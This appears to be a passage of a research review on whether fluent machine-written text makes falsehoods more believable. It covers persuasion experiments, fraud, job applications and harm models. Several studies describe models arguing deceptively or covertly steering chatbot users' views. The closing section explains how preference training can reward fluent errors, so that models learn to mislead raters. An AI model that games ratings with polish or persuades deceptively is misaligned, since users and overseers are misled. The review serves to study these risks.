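On a seven-point scale, the students gave the accurate dialogue an average of 5.30 for credibility, the moderate one 3.73 and the extreme one 3.36. The difference between the last two was not significant, and Rządeczka and colleagues infer that people sort claims into good and bad without noticing how bad the bad ones are. The data don't support that inference, because with only 33 students in each group, the true difference could easily be as large as one point.

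Students who were more aware that their own views might be wrong gave the pseudoscientific dialogues lower ratings (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46) but were no harsher on the accurate one, so they seem to have been more discerning, not just more suspicious. Fluency evidently didn't overwhelm the students' judgment, but it may still have made the pseudoscience more credible than a clumsy version would have been. The experiment didn't test this, because no student read a clumsy version.

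These students did much better than the participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, who could not tell fluent fabrications from true texts. The claim that brains are full of toxins may simply sound odd to a student. A wrong date or dose in an otherwise sensible paragraph would give readers much less reason to be suspicious.

### Whether machine text is easier to read

Machine text often doesn't score well on measures of readability, which counts against the idea that it is more believable because it is easier to read. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, collected 1,498 articles by professional fact-checkers rebutting false claims about COVID-19. They compared these with rebuttals of the same claims by GPT-4 and two smaller models. By standard formulas, the models' articles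 were significantly harder to read, and they also sounded less certain.

In a second part of the study, 99 Americans compared pairs of articles of similar length, one by a human and one by a model, without knowing that AI had written any of them. They found the model's article clearer in about 62% of 495 comparisons and more persuasive in about the same share. In explaining their choices, they said the models used everyday terms, started with the main point and kept a calm tone. They sometimes described the human articles as rambling or angry.

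Readability formulas mainly measure the length of words and sentences, so a text can score as difficult and still be fluent. A well-organised article with long words, for example, may be easier to follow than a disorganised one with short words. Ease of reading could therefore still explain the preference in this study, but only if ease means more than short words and sentences. The articles were also rebuttals, and Zhou and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the models' versions. References to reputable sources impressed participants, but a model can invent such references.

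The results for news are less clear. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), true articles about South Africa generally had higher readability scores than machine-written false ones, but people didn't consistently find the more readable articles more credible. South Africans relied more on what they knew, while people from other countries paid more attention to writing quality and tone. This fits the suggestion that style matters more to readers who can't judge the content. But South Africans' knowledge didn't protect them from the false articles, since they were especially good at recognising true news but worse at spotting the fabrications.

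Text that is harder to read can also be more persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Claude's messages were longer and used more complex vocabulary, yet participants followed its advice more often, whether it was truthful or deceptive. Claude's confident wording, especially its use of emphatic words such as "absolutely", partly explained the advantage. The advantage shrank over repeated interactions, particularly once participants had seen Claude argue confidently for wrong answers.

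### AI against expert persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people in the studies then available. Results varied widely, and models seemed to do better in conversations than in single messages. A larger set of experiments has since shown that newer models have a clear advantage over people in conversation, and provides some evidence about why.

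In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they agreed with a British policy proposal before and after they chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had helped choose the proposals and had been paid to research them. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points out of 100, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

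AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the next experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. These limits reduced AI's effect by 4.2 points, and it then did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

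The short replies were presumably about as fluent as the long ones, so fluency probably doesn't explain those 4.2 points. The amount of information is a better explanation. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their minds. AI also used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, so confident wording doesn't explain its advantage here.

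People were poor at noticing when the claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. This result is more worrying than the one from the health dialogues, because it suggests that readers who would reject an absurd claim on its own may still miss errors scattered among plausible facts.

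Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. But in a separate experiment, AI also influenced how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children right after a conversation. Compared with those who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

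### Fluency as the cause

Fluency could account for much of the credibility of both machine and human propaganda, even though the two score the same or nearly the same. Professional propagandists presumably avoid most of the mistakes that lowered trust on the health forum, so a language model would have little to correct.

Where machines have an advantage, something other than fluency often explains it at least as well. The debaters wrote good English but could not type facts as fast as AI. ChatGPT's largest advantage in Spain and the UK was for articles that rejected one particular claim, and better grammar should have helped its other articles just as much. GPT-3's tweets fit the fluency explanation best, because people judged them faster and believed more of them whether they were true or false, though the advantage for false tweets was only three percentage points.

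Language models can probably add the most credibility to falsehoods by people who write badly, such as fraudsters working in a second language. A model could prevent the loss of trust that misspellings cause just by correcting them. None of these studies singled out such writers, so the studies' averages may understate how much a model helps them.

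## What happens to trust when all text is fluent

Bad spelling helps readers recognize fraud, but fraudsters can use a language model to correct it. If most writers use language models, nearly all text will be fluent, whether true or false. Readers might keep trusting fluent text out of habit, or they might start to distrust it even when it is true.

### When fluency is a useful clue

According to one account, people trust statements that are easy to take in because experience has taught them that such statements are usually true. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, used Bayes' theorem to work out when this habit is justified. The same theorem applies to well-written prose. Let t be the share of claims that are true, q the share of true claims that are fluent, and r the share of false claims that are fluent. The probability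 that a fluent claim is true is then

P(true | fluent) = tq / (tq + (1 − t)r)

Suppose 70% of the claims someone reads are true. Suppose also that people who are careful with facts tend to be careful with grammar, so that 80% of the true claims are fluent but only 40% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 560 are true and fluent, and 120 are false and fluent. A fluent claim is therefore true 82% of the time (560 out of 680), while a clumsy one is true only 44% of the time.

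Now suppose language models make false claims as fluent as true ones, so that r also rises to 80%. A fluent claim is then true 70% of the time, just like any other claim. A reader who keeps the old habit will still be 82% confident in it. Of every 1,000 fluent claims, this reader will expect about 176 to be false, but 300 will be.

| Share of true claims that are fluent | Share of false claims that are fluent | Chance that a fluent claim is true | Chance that a clumsy claim is true |
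|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 82% | 44% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 95% | 66% | 90% |

The old habit also makes readers too suspicious of clumsy claims, which hurts honest people who write badly. If fraudsters polished almost everything and honest people didn't always bother, as in the last row, fluency would be a weak sign of falsehood and clumsiness a fairly strong sign of truth.

These numbers are only illustrations, and Reber and Unkelbach noted that there was little research on how often easy statements are true in everyday life. Their own analysis dealt mainly with repetition, which makes a statement easier to process whether or not it is true, so they assumed that q and r were equal. They still concluded that ease is a reliable clue as long as most of what people hear is true.

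"Reliable" here means only that people who go by ease will be right more often than wrong. In one of the paper's examples, 90% of easy statements are true, and people accept 60% of them regardless of which are true, so they are right 58% of the time. Someone who accepted every one of these statements would be right 90% of the time without paying attention to ease. So ease can lead people to mostly true beliefs without helping them tell true statements from false ones.

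For people to learn this habit from experience, true statements have to feel easier than false ones. Psychologists tested this in five experiments with 712 participants. People found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, and true sums easier to read or listen to than false ones. But when people didn't know whether the statements were true, the true ones were no easier to read. Ease seems to reflect what people already believe, so it is probably a poor guide to the accuracy of a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar topic.

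### Unlearning the habit

*Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) found that people can learn in a single session to believe hard-to-read claims over easy-to-read ones. Participants first judged statements with obvious answers, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold". One group saw the true statements in clear colours and the false ones in pale colours, which are harder to read. Another group saw the reverse. Everyone then judged obscure claims, such as one about how cactuses reproduce, and was more likely to believe those in the type of colour, clear or pale, that had earlier gone with true statements.

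Silva and colleagues found that trust in repeated statements was harder to reverse than trust in statements in clear colours. They gave 45 students feedback on 60 easy statements. The false statements were all in clear colours for some students and all repeated from earlier for the others. Afterwards, the students trained with colours called 46% of clear statements true and 51% of pale ones, so their preference had reversed slightly. The students trained with repetition still called 62% of repeated statements true, compared with 54% of new ones.

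The difference between the two groups was significant (p = .04), but with so few students its size is very uncertain. Silva and colleagues suggest that a lifetime of hearing true statements repeated has made the link too strong for a short lesson to undo. If people have spent as long associating good prose with competent authors, that habit may be just as hard to break, though neither experiment varied the quality of the prose.

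Language models seem more likely to make fluency uninformative than to turn it into a sign of falsehood. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014) tested a similar case in *When Fluency Signals Truth*. In the first of their five experiments, 88 students judged 56 obscure statements, some easy to read and some hard. All the statements were true, but some students got feedback implying that the easy ones were true and the hard ones false, while others got feedback implying that ease was unrelated to truth. Across the experiments, people relied on ease more when it had seemed to give them right answers. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, similarly concluded that the feeling of ease is automatic, but that people can change how they interpret it.

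Outside the laboratory, people rarely learn whether they were right to believe something. Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold on a chatbot's advice will usually recover anyway, and may conclude that the advice was good. Even a clear correction may not reduce trust. In Martindale and Carpuat's pilot study, readers who had believed a fluent mistranslation did not lose trust in it after they saw the correct version.

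People may not always need feedback, because a general belief about what they are reading can have the same effect. Reber and Unkelbach cite research by Skurnik and colleagues (2000), who found that people treated familiarity as a sign of falsehood if they believed most familiar statements were false. But such lessons may apply only in the setting where people learned them. Reber and Unkelbach point out that experienced readers of murder mysteries know the obvious solution is never right. Presumably, these readers don't apply that rule to everyday problems. Likewise, someone who learns to ignore polish in a chatbot's answers might still fall for a polished email.

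### When everything is easy to read

If all text were well written, good prose might lose some of its influence even if readers never changed their habits. Some psychologists think that ease affects judgment mainly when it is greater than people expect. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams (1998), in which people read a list of real and invented words and later said which ones they had seen before. They mistook pronounceable inventions such as "hension" for words on the list more often than they did real words, even though the real words were easier to read. This is probably because nobody is surprised when a real word is easy to read.

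Similar evidence exists for judgments of truth. Hansen and colleagues found that clear print increased belief when it followed pale print, but not when it followed other clear print. In an experiment by Dechêne and colleagues (2009), repeated statements seemed truer when mixed with new ones, but not when every statement was a repeat. By analogy, a fluent paragraph might get extra trust from readers of a forum full of misspelled posts, but not from people who read only chatbot answers.

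It's too early to rely on this. Aktepe and Heck could not reproduce the result for print, and none of these experiments used passages of good and bad prose. Even if the analogy holds, uniform fluency would reduce belief in true statements as well as false ones. It might also make the remaining clumsy texts stand out more, so that mistakes count more heavily against people who write without a language model.

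### The case of cover letters

Job applications provide some of the best evidence about what happens when writing that used to take effort takes almost none. A letter written for a particular job can be what economists call a costly signal. It is evidence of a good applicant because good applicants find the effort more worthwhile than poor ones do.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score about 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they fitted the job.

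Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, the equivalent cut was $14.85. The average winning price was a little over $100 in both periods.

Employers had good reason to care less about the proposals. In the earlier period, applicants who spent longer on their proposals got higher scores, and hired applicants with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for proposals before ChatGPT, and people who spent longer on them tended to get lower scores. In the later period as a whole, scores varied more than before but no longer predicted how well the job would go.

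Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market as if proposals carried no useful information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of applicants 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The real market had probably changed less than this by 2024, because employers still gave proposals some weight.

The study is weaker evidence about fluency itself. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for a tailored proposal, but a score combining clear English, professional tone, and mentions of relevant skills and experience had no significant effect on their choices. Applicants could write one polished proposal and paste it into every application, so polish was a poor sign of the effort they had put into any one of them. *Labor market signals* (2026) similarly reports that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but did not get them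 more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters.

Employers adjusted quickly. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed 5.8 million applications on the same site around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer replied fell by 51.8%, while the correlation between replies and applicants' reputation on the site rose by 22%. The fall began within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired someone for similar work.

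Tailoring also lost value in letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters those were. Cui and colleagues warn that relying on reputation may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in overall hiring or wages, though their data end five months after the launch.

Experiments described by Columbia Business School also suggest that generative AI makes applications only somewhat less informative. It reduced evaluators' ability to distinguish skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4% to 9%.

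Employers have money at stake and see the results of their choices. Someone reading health advice may have as much at stake but never learn whether the advice was right, so the employers' quick adjustment is only weak evidence that other readers will adjust.

### Fluent fabrications and true text

Zhang and colleagues argue that prose in general is no longer a reliable sign of a writer's competence. Good writing used to require education and effort, so readers treated it as such a sign, and many still do even though it is now easy to produce. The researchers cite their experiment as support, in which participants did not reliably tell fluent fabrications from true texts.

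That result doesn't show that people found the two kinds of text equally believable, because the experiment was too small to rule out a modest ability to tell them apart. Each of the 81 participants rated three texts from 0 to 10, but only one of the three had neither an AI label nor a display of evidence, so the comparison uses one rating per participant. Calculated from the p-value of .43, the 95% confidence interval runs from fabrications being rated about 1.7 points higher to true texts being rated about 0.7 points higher.

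The topics in this comparison also differed. The fabrications were about silk and matcha tea, while the only true text was about quantum computing, which participants may have felt less sure about. But some participants said they had judged by style, including one who went by "how the text was worded and flowed".

Participants did much better when they saw how many of a text's claims had supporting sources, with true texts averaging 8.08 and fabrications 3.93. But the researchers had set this display by hand so that it was always right. When they tested an automatic version on 200 answers from a language model, it scored a sound answer above a hallucinated one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers can use evidence in place of fluency, but providing reliable evidence automatically is much harder.

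### Distrust of polished text

Readers who learn that fluent text can be false may also become too suspicious. If 70% of fluent claims are true, a reader who rejects all of them will avoid 300 falsehoods in every 1,000 claims but miss 700 truths.

Most of the evidence on this risk comes from experiments with AI labels. Zhang and colleagues cite Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate, even if they were true or written by people. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to people assuming that AI did all the work.

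Other experiments, including Ptaszek and Metzger's, have found little or no such effect. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, true texts with an AI label averaged 6.70, higher than the 5.78 for true texts without one. But the labelled true texts were about silk and matcha, so the topics may explain the difference.

Researchers in China showed 433 people eight health posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social media site Weibo, four accurate and four misleading. Some posts, chosen at random for each person, carried a red notice saying AI had generated them. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and it raised the credibility of misleading ones.

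The researchers suggest that people see AI as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which makes its explanations less convincing. A simpler explanation may be that the notice made people less certain. They already tended to believe the accurate posts and doubt the misleading ones, so uncertainty would have moved both sets of ratings towards the middle. With only eight posts, it is hard to know whether the pattern would appear with other content.

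These experiments don't show whether people have started to distrust good prose itself, because polish is at most a hint that AI was involved, whereas a label is explicit. But the recruiters in *Labor market signals* valued good human-written letters more once they learned that applicants were using language models, so knowing about AI can change how people judge writing.

When true and false claims are equally fluent, readers do better to judge the source than to trust or distrust polish. The formula then reduces to t, the share of claims that are true, which readers can estimate separately for each source. A fluent claim from a source that is right 95% of the time deserves about 95% confidence, while the same sentence from a propagandist deserves far less. Employers on Freelancer.com did something similar when they turned to applicants' reputations. Estimating t is harder for a chatbot,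 because the same model may be very accurate about common questions and much less accurate about obscure ones, such as people's birthdays.

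## How much fluency adds to the harm done

Fluent wording may lead people to believe a falsehood more and check it less, but the harm also depends on how many people read it, how many act on it, and what happens to them when they do. For example, someone who wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds but never catches a cold is not harmed by the belief.

### A simple model

One rough way to combine these factors is to multiply them:

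harm = N × b × a × (1 − c) × D

N is the number of people who read the text, b is the share of them who believe it, and a is the share of believers who set out to act on it. c is the share of those acts that a later check stops, for instance when a pharmacist spots a wrong dose. D is the average damage per act that goes ahead.

Suppose 10,000 people read some false advice, a tenth of those who believe it try to follow it, and each successful attempt does one unit of damage. If the advice is clumsy, 30% of readers believe it and checks stop half of the attempts. If it is fluent, 35% believe it and checks stop only 30% of attempts. The table compares these two versions with two more extreme cases.

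| Version | Readers (N) | Believe it (b) | Acts stopped (c) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 10,000 | 30% | 50% | 150 |
| Fluent | 10,000 | 35% | 30% | 245 |
| Fluent, with every reader convinced and no checks | 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 1,000 |
| Clumsy, with ten times the readers | 100,000 | 30% | 50% | 1,500 |

The fluent version does 63% more harm than the clumsy one, mostly because people check it less. The harm would be 175 if fluency changed only belief and 210 if it changed only checking. But a tenfold increase in readers outweighs anything fluency could do through belief and checking, because the number of readers can keep growing while the shares who believe or check can't go above 100%.

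All of these numbers are invented. The increase in belief from 30% to 35% is modest compared with some of the evidence. It is a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations, close to the effect of clear print in the original colour experiment. A shift as large as the loss of trust from five misspellings on the health forum would raise the share of believers from 30% to between 41% and 49%. The figures for checking aren't based on any such evidence, which is a serious gap because checking accounts for most of the difference between the two versions.

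The model also treats the factors as independent, which they may not be. People who are convinced only by the fluent version might be less sure of the claim than other believers, and so less likely to act on it. A ridiculous story might attract many readers but convince few of them.

### The objection that reach is the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. In terms of the model, they think the number of readers limits the harm, and better writing does little to increase the harm.

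Looking professional can make an online source more credible. But people who make up stories could already polish them with ordinary tools, and many haven't bothered. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and see very little misinformation, so they wouldn't notice if it improved. The people who read a lot of it are a small and very active group, often strongly partisan or distrustful of institutions. They look for such stories and already have plenty to choose from, so more or better stories wouldn't make them read much more.

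Their other main reason is that AI can improve reliable news too. Reliable content is so much more common that, by one estimate they cite, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation. Simon and Altay later made a similar case in *Generative AI and elections*.

The estimate is about the balance between true and false content, not how much harm a particular falsehood does. Suppose people read 50 accurate stories for every false one, and better prose increases the number of people who believe each story by 10%. Accurate stories still have far more believers in total, but the false one now misleads 10% more people.

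Limited reach doesn't change how fluent and clumsy versions compare either, provided both have the same audience. In the example above, the fluent version does 63% more harm whether 100 people read it or a million do. But the extra harm is about one unit of damage with 100 readers and 9,500 units with a million. If Simon, Altay and Mercier are right about reach, step four of the argument can still be true, but for most made-up news stories it would hardly matter.

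Their objection is much weaker for chatbots' own mistakes, which they set aside. They expected these mistakes to mislead people with low online literacy, but saw no clear way for them to spread and become a significant risk to society. But a wrong answer can do harm without spreading. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dose already wants the information and is paying attention to it. If a chatbot answered a million health questions a day and got 4% of them wrong, it would give 40,000 wrong answers a day, each to someone who had asked the question. Many of the mistakes would be trivial, but people who believed a wrong answer might also be more likely to act on it than people who believed a false news story, because people often ask such questions when they have a decision to make.

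Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They can't rule out larger harms elsewhere, although they note that the benefits could be larger there too.

### Persuasion inside and outside experiments

Experiments with newer models have weakened the argument, reasonable in 2023, that persuasion is difficult and political messages usually have small effects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a single message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of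 the conversation's effect remained a month later. AI can also change behaviour, as shown by donations to Save the Children in an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people but calls this the "easy" part and says the hard part is getting their attention. Political scientists similarly distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, which correspond roughly to N and b in the model. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Simon reports that they estimated the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, at $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. A campaign could therefore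 use AI to persuade between 1.3 and 2.1 voters for the price of one by traditional methods, a useful saving that would hardly transform politics.

Reaching people has been difficult in practice. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. So for every 10,000 people targeted, about 17 to 34 had anything like the long conversations that work so well in experiments.

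Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. That is much weaker evidence, because many things affect elections and polling errors, and the advertising might have helped Republicans avoid a worse result. Similarly, in OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that had used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

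The best test so far, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups and followed their use of a chatbot for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, but the third then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

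Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with only two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate about politics.

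Both chatbots presumably wrote fluent English, so fluency is unlikely to explain why one had ten times the effect of the other. A more likely explanation is that people rarely raised the policy themselves and didn't discuss it at length when they did. The result is reassuring about covert political persuasion, but less so about false answers to direct questions. Participants already had a view on the policy, and the chatbot had to wait for a chance to argue against it. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together has raised the subject themselves and may have no view on it.

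### Misleading posts on X

Text that spreads widely may not be the text people find most believable. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) studied 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, all of which had a Community Note. These notes are corrections written by X's users, and they appear once enough users with differing views rate them helpful. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated if a note referred to AI content, as notes did for 6,024 posts (7.3%).

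A language model rated how plausible each post would be to a general audience. It put 76.83% of the AI-generated posts in the lowest of three categories, compared with 61.50% of the others. Three people compared pairs of posts from a sample and largely agreed with the model's ratings. After allowing for subject, type of media, account size and other differences, the AI-generated posts still received 15.91% more reposts and 19.25% more likes, and X displayed them 12.28% more often.

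Across all the posts, those in the higher believability categories received fewer likes and impressions. People may share an absurd picture because it is funny, and 18.73% of the AI-generated posts were entertainment, compared with 9.89% of the others. Health was the subject of 3.80% of the AI-generated posts and 11.22% of the others.

These differences roughly cancel out in the model. Before any adjustment, the AI-generated posts received about 40% more impressions on average than the others but were about 40% less likely to be rated in the middle or top category for believability. Multiplying the two ratios (1.40 × 0.60) gives 0.84, so an average AI-generated post would mislead about 16% fewer people. This estimate is very crude, because a believability rating is not the share of readers who believe a post.

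The study also provides little evidence about prose. Only 12.63% of the AI-generated posts had no picture, video or animation, so many of the ratings probably reflect unconvincing images. Drolsbach and colleagues may have counted the most fluent machine-written posts as human, because a note can mention AI only if its author noticed or suspected it.

### Corrections

Other people besides the reader can stop a falsehood from doing harm. A doctor can refuse to prescribe antibiotics for a cold, however well written the advice that led the patient to ask for them. If doctors stopped 80% of the acts that readers' own checks had missed, the harm in the first example would fall from 150 units to 30 for the clumsy version and from 245 to 49 for the fluent one. The fluent version would still do 63% more harm, but the gap would shrink from 95 units to 19.

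Corrections can work even after a fluent falsehood has persuaded someone. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models told to argue for the theory substantially raised belief in it, but later corrections reversed the increase.

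Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. Conversations that argued against a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on what people wrote, while conversations that promoted one had little effect. If real posts follow the same pattern, people misled by a chatbot may not spread the falsehood to many others, though they would still be misled themselves.

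Correcting a false claim may be more useful than warning people about its source. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, in which people were given a misleading AI-written article. Warning them beforehand about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Debunking the content reduced that influence, but only a warning and a debunking together eliminated it.

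Corrections help only if they arrive in time. A correction the next morning can change what someone thinks about a conspiracy theory, but it can't undo an overdose. And in daily life nobody corrects each chatbot answer, because usually only the user has seen it.

### Scams that are meant to look implausible

A less believable message can sometimes do more harm than a more believable one. The best-known argument for this is in Cormac Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012). Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asks why fraudsters keep sending emails that offer a share of a Nigerian fortune in return for an advance payment, when so many people recognise the story.

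Answering replies takes a fraudster time, and most people who reply to a plausible message will become suspicious before they pay anything. When potential victims are rare, these false positives can make the scheme unprofitable. In Herley's analysis, if potential victims become ten times rarer, the number a fraudster finds can fall by a factor of 1,000. A ridiculous story drives away nearly everyone except the most credulous, so the people who reply are much more likely to pay. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) quotes Herley as saying that less outlandish wording would bring in more replies but less profit.

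Suppose a plausible message gets 1,000 replies, including 10 from people who would eventually pay, and a ridiculous one gets 100 replies, including 8 from eventual payers. A fraudster with time for only 100 conversations would find about 1 victim with the plausible message and 8 with the ridiculous one. In the model's terms, the ridiculous message has a much lower b but a much higher a.

This argument is theoretical, and the evidence for it is thin. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Fraudsters may just have copied the Nigerian story from others who had made money with it. Perhaps inexperienced fraudsters send most of these emails and seldom succeed, while a few people with better stories make most of the profit.

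Herley's argument is also about implausible stories, which need not be badly written. An email from a prince's lawyer offering millions of dollars could be in perfect English and still put off nearly everyone. Some advice pages stretch the argument to cover language mistakes. *The clever reason scammers can’t spell* (University of St Andrews, 2019), for instance, says that spelling mistakes in scam emails are normally deliberate. Misspellings might screen out careful readers in the same way as implausible stories, but Herley's analysis doesn't show that they do.

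Language models may also remove the reason for screening people out. *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2023) argues that the labour of persuading people after they reply is what limits fraud, and that language models are about to change this. In the example above, a scammer who could follow up all 1,000 replies to the plausible message would find 10 victims, compared with 8 from the ridiculous one. The plausible message would then do more harm, as the five-step argument predicts.

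There is some evidence that models can take over these conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared models with human operators in long conversations of the kind that romance fraudsters use, and WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reports that the models built more trust. However, more trust does not necessarily mean more money lost, and better prose may not be the reason for the difference.

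### Garbled instructions and informal posts

Clumsy wording can also do more harm by leading people to do something worse than the false sentence recommends. Suppose patients should take one tablet of a medicine every 12 hours, but the leaflet says "Take one tablet every 24 hours." People who follow it take half the dose they need. If the same false instruction is printed as "Take one tablet every 2 4 hours," some readers will ask a pharmacist, but others may think it means every two to four hours and take 6 to 12 tablets a day.

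If the clean version leads 100 people to take too little, at one unit of damage each, the harm is 100. Suppose the garbled version leads 60 of them to ask a pharmacist, 35 to read it as 24 hours and take too little, and 5 to take far too much, at 20 units each. The harm is then 35 + 100 = 135, even though most readers checked with a pharmacist. In the example at the start of this section, the clumsy version would do more harm than the fluent one if its average damage per act were more than 63% higher.

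Garbled text is most likely to do harm when people have to act and can't ask anyone for help, as with a family doctor who used machine translation at six in the morning because there was no interpreter. A baffling instruction is safer than a fluent false one for a reader who can ignore it, but someone who needs the medicine that night may have to guess what it means.

Rough writing may also help a falsehood by making it seem authentic. Simon, Altay and Mercier suggest that people who spread misinformation sometimes leave it unpolished partly because a more professional text may be less appealing or seem less genuine. They add that crude methods already work well, since journalists and fact-checkers have more trouble with real pictures taken out of context, and with simple edits such as cropping, than with sophisticated fakes.

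However, writing can be informal without being clumsy. "Took antibiotics on Monday, cold gone by Wednesday!" sounds like an ordinary person and has no mistakes, and a language model can write it as easily as a press release. So a propagandist may not have to give up fluency to seem authentic. Mistakes would help only if they made such a post even more convincing, and the experiment with reviews of a heartburn medicine provides no reliable evidence that they do.

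## Why raters and training reward fluent errors

Language models learn to write clean prose in pretraining, and developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. If raters notice bad wording more readily than false statements, improving a model's wording can raise its ratings more than correcting its facts.

### How preference training works

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. First, people judge a set of answers, often by choosing the better of two. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

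A standard formula connects these scores to the raters' choices. If answers A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), then

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Suppose raters choose correctly spelled advice over the same advice with misspellings 80% of the time, but choose true advice over an equally well-written falsehood only 55% of the time. The reward model will learn a reward gap of about 1.4 between correctly spelled and misspelled advice, but only 0.2 between true and false advice. Correcting the spelling therefore raises the language model's reward about seven times as much as correcting the falsehood.

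Once a model spells everything correctly, it can earn more reward only through better facts or something else raters notice, such as length or a confident tone.

An error can also affect far more people when a rater misses it than when a reader does, because the rating may make similar errors more common in the answers everyone gets.

### False answers compared with ungrammatical ones

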